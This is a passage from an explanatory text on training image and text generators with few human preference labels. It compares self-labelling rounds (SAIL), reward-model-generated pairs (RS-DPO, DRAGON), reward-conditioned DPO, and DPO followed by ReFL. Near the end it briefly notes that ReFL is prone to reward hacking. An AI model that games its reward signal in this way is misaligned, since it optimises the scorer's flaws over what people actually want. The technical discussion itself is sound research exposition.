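The human-labelled pairs remain important throughout. Without them, the second round lowered PickScore from 20.89 to 20.86 instead of raising it to 20.95. He and colleagues report that images from different random starting points became alike, while the generator's confidence in its own rankings rose above 90%. Even with the human pairs, the gains may not continue for long. On PartiPrompts, another set of test prompts, the ImageReward score fell from 0.320 to 0.307 in the last round reported.

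The loop adds no new information about what people want, because the implicit reward comes from the 50,000 human labels and the original generator, and the new prompts contain no judgements. If the labels do not show whether people mind six-fingered hands, further rounds will not show it either. If the first round wrongly trained the generator to favour oversaturated colours, later rounds will probably strengthen that error.

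A reward model can make a small set of labels go further in two ways. It applies the learned preferences to new prompts and to the generator's own images, which the human pairs may not cover. It also produces clearer comparisons, since the best and worst of eight images usually differ more than two random ones. The benefit of clearer comparisons seems to be small, because when He and colleagues used random pairs instead, the ImageReward score after one round fell only from 0.114 to 0.106.

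Part of the improvement may also come from moving further away from the original generator. In the ideal case, where every round finds the best generator for the same reward r, each one multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). The initial training plus three rounds would give

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(4r(x,y)/β),

which is also the result of training once with a quarter of the β. To find out how much the generated pairs contribute, one would have to compare SAIL with plain DPO on the same 50,000 pairs, trained for longer or with a smaller β.

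Another experiment by He and colleagues fits this interpretation. Two rounds of SAIL raised ImageReward from 0.206 to 0.430 when they started from the model trained on all the Pick-a-Pic pairs, but added only 0.101 when they started from the 50,000-pair model. SAIL therefore does more than make up for missing labels, and it improves a good starting model more than a weak one.

That is discouraging for a project with 2,000 pairs, because its first model would rank new images less accurately. If the implicit reward is right 60% of the time, the margin between correct and wrong generated labels is only 20 percentage points, compared with 50 points at 75% accuracy. Generating more pairs would not solve this, because the same mistakes would recur. The evidence for SAIL also comes from automatic scorers, some of which share DPO's training data or were built for the same general preferences, so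 a human comparison would be more convincing.

In experiments with text, the benefit of automatic labels depended heavily on how they were produced. Tao and colleagues used several kinds of automatic label to expand their 1,000 dialogue pairs eightfold. The reward model's best-of-16 score rose from 1.49 to 1.93 when a well-trained reward model labelled the new replies, and to 1.77 when the language model labelled its own. The score fell to 1.32 when the labels were based only on the probability the language model assigned to each reply.

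Self-labelling mainly helps DPO. It saves human labels and avoids a separate reward model, at the cost of generating many more outputs.

### Combining the two methods

A developer can also fit a reward model to the human labels and use it to create training pairs for DPO. This keeps the reward model's better ranking of new outputs but avoids reinforcement learning. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models. The starting generator writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the pairs whose scores differ by more than a threshold. One prompt with sixteen replies can supply up to 120 pairs.

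The threshold on the score gap is useful when the reward model has learned from few labels, because such a model is more likely to misjudge two replies with similar scores. Setting the threshold too high leaves only obvious comparisons, and perhaps more cases where an error in the reward model inflates one reply's score. Swamy and colleagues' online DPO uses the same idea but keeps only the best and worst of 25 replies.

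RS-DPO takes its pairs from the starting generator, so they become outdated as training changes the generator. *DRAGON* avoids this by generating new pairs before every update, which takes more computing time. Neither approach needs more human labels once the reward model is ready.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues use scores differently in their paper on reward-augmented data. They propose reward-conditioned DPO to stop DPO from discarding outputs nearly as good as the preferred one. The method adds a target score to the prompt and makes two training pairs from each original pair. If two replies score 9 and 8, the first counts as preferred when the target is 9, and the second when the target is 8. After training, the user always asks for the highest score.

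The generator learns that the second reply is good but not the best, which an ordinary preference label cannot show. The method doubles the number of pairs without adding human judgements, but it requires a score for every output. Those scores can come from an AI judge, a reward model or people who rate outputs instead of comparing them. If a reward model supplies the scores, the generator also learns that model's errors.

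Developers can also run the two kinds of training one after the other. Chen and colleagues trained the song generator WanSong first with DPO, to improve the songs' overall structure, and then with ReFL, whose gradient can adjust each song's details. Keeping the ReFL stage short and leaving it until last also helps because ReFL is more prone to reward hacking than DPO.

With few labels, ReFL is the riskier of the two stages because it relies on the reward model's gradient. A developer could use the small set of labels for DPO and an existing reward model trained on more data for ReFL, if that model rewards the same qualities.
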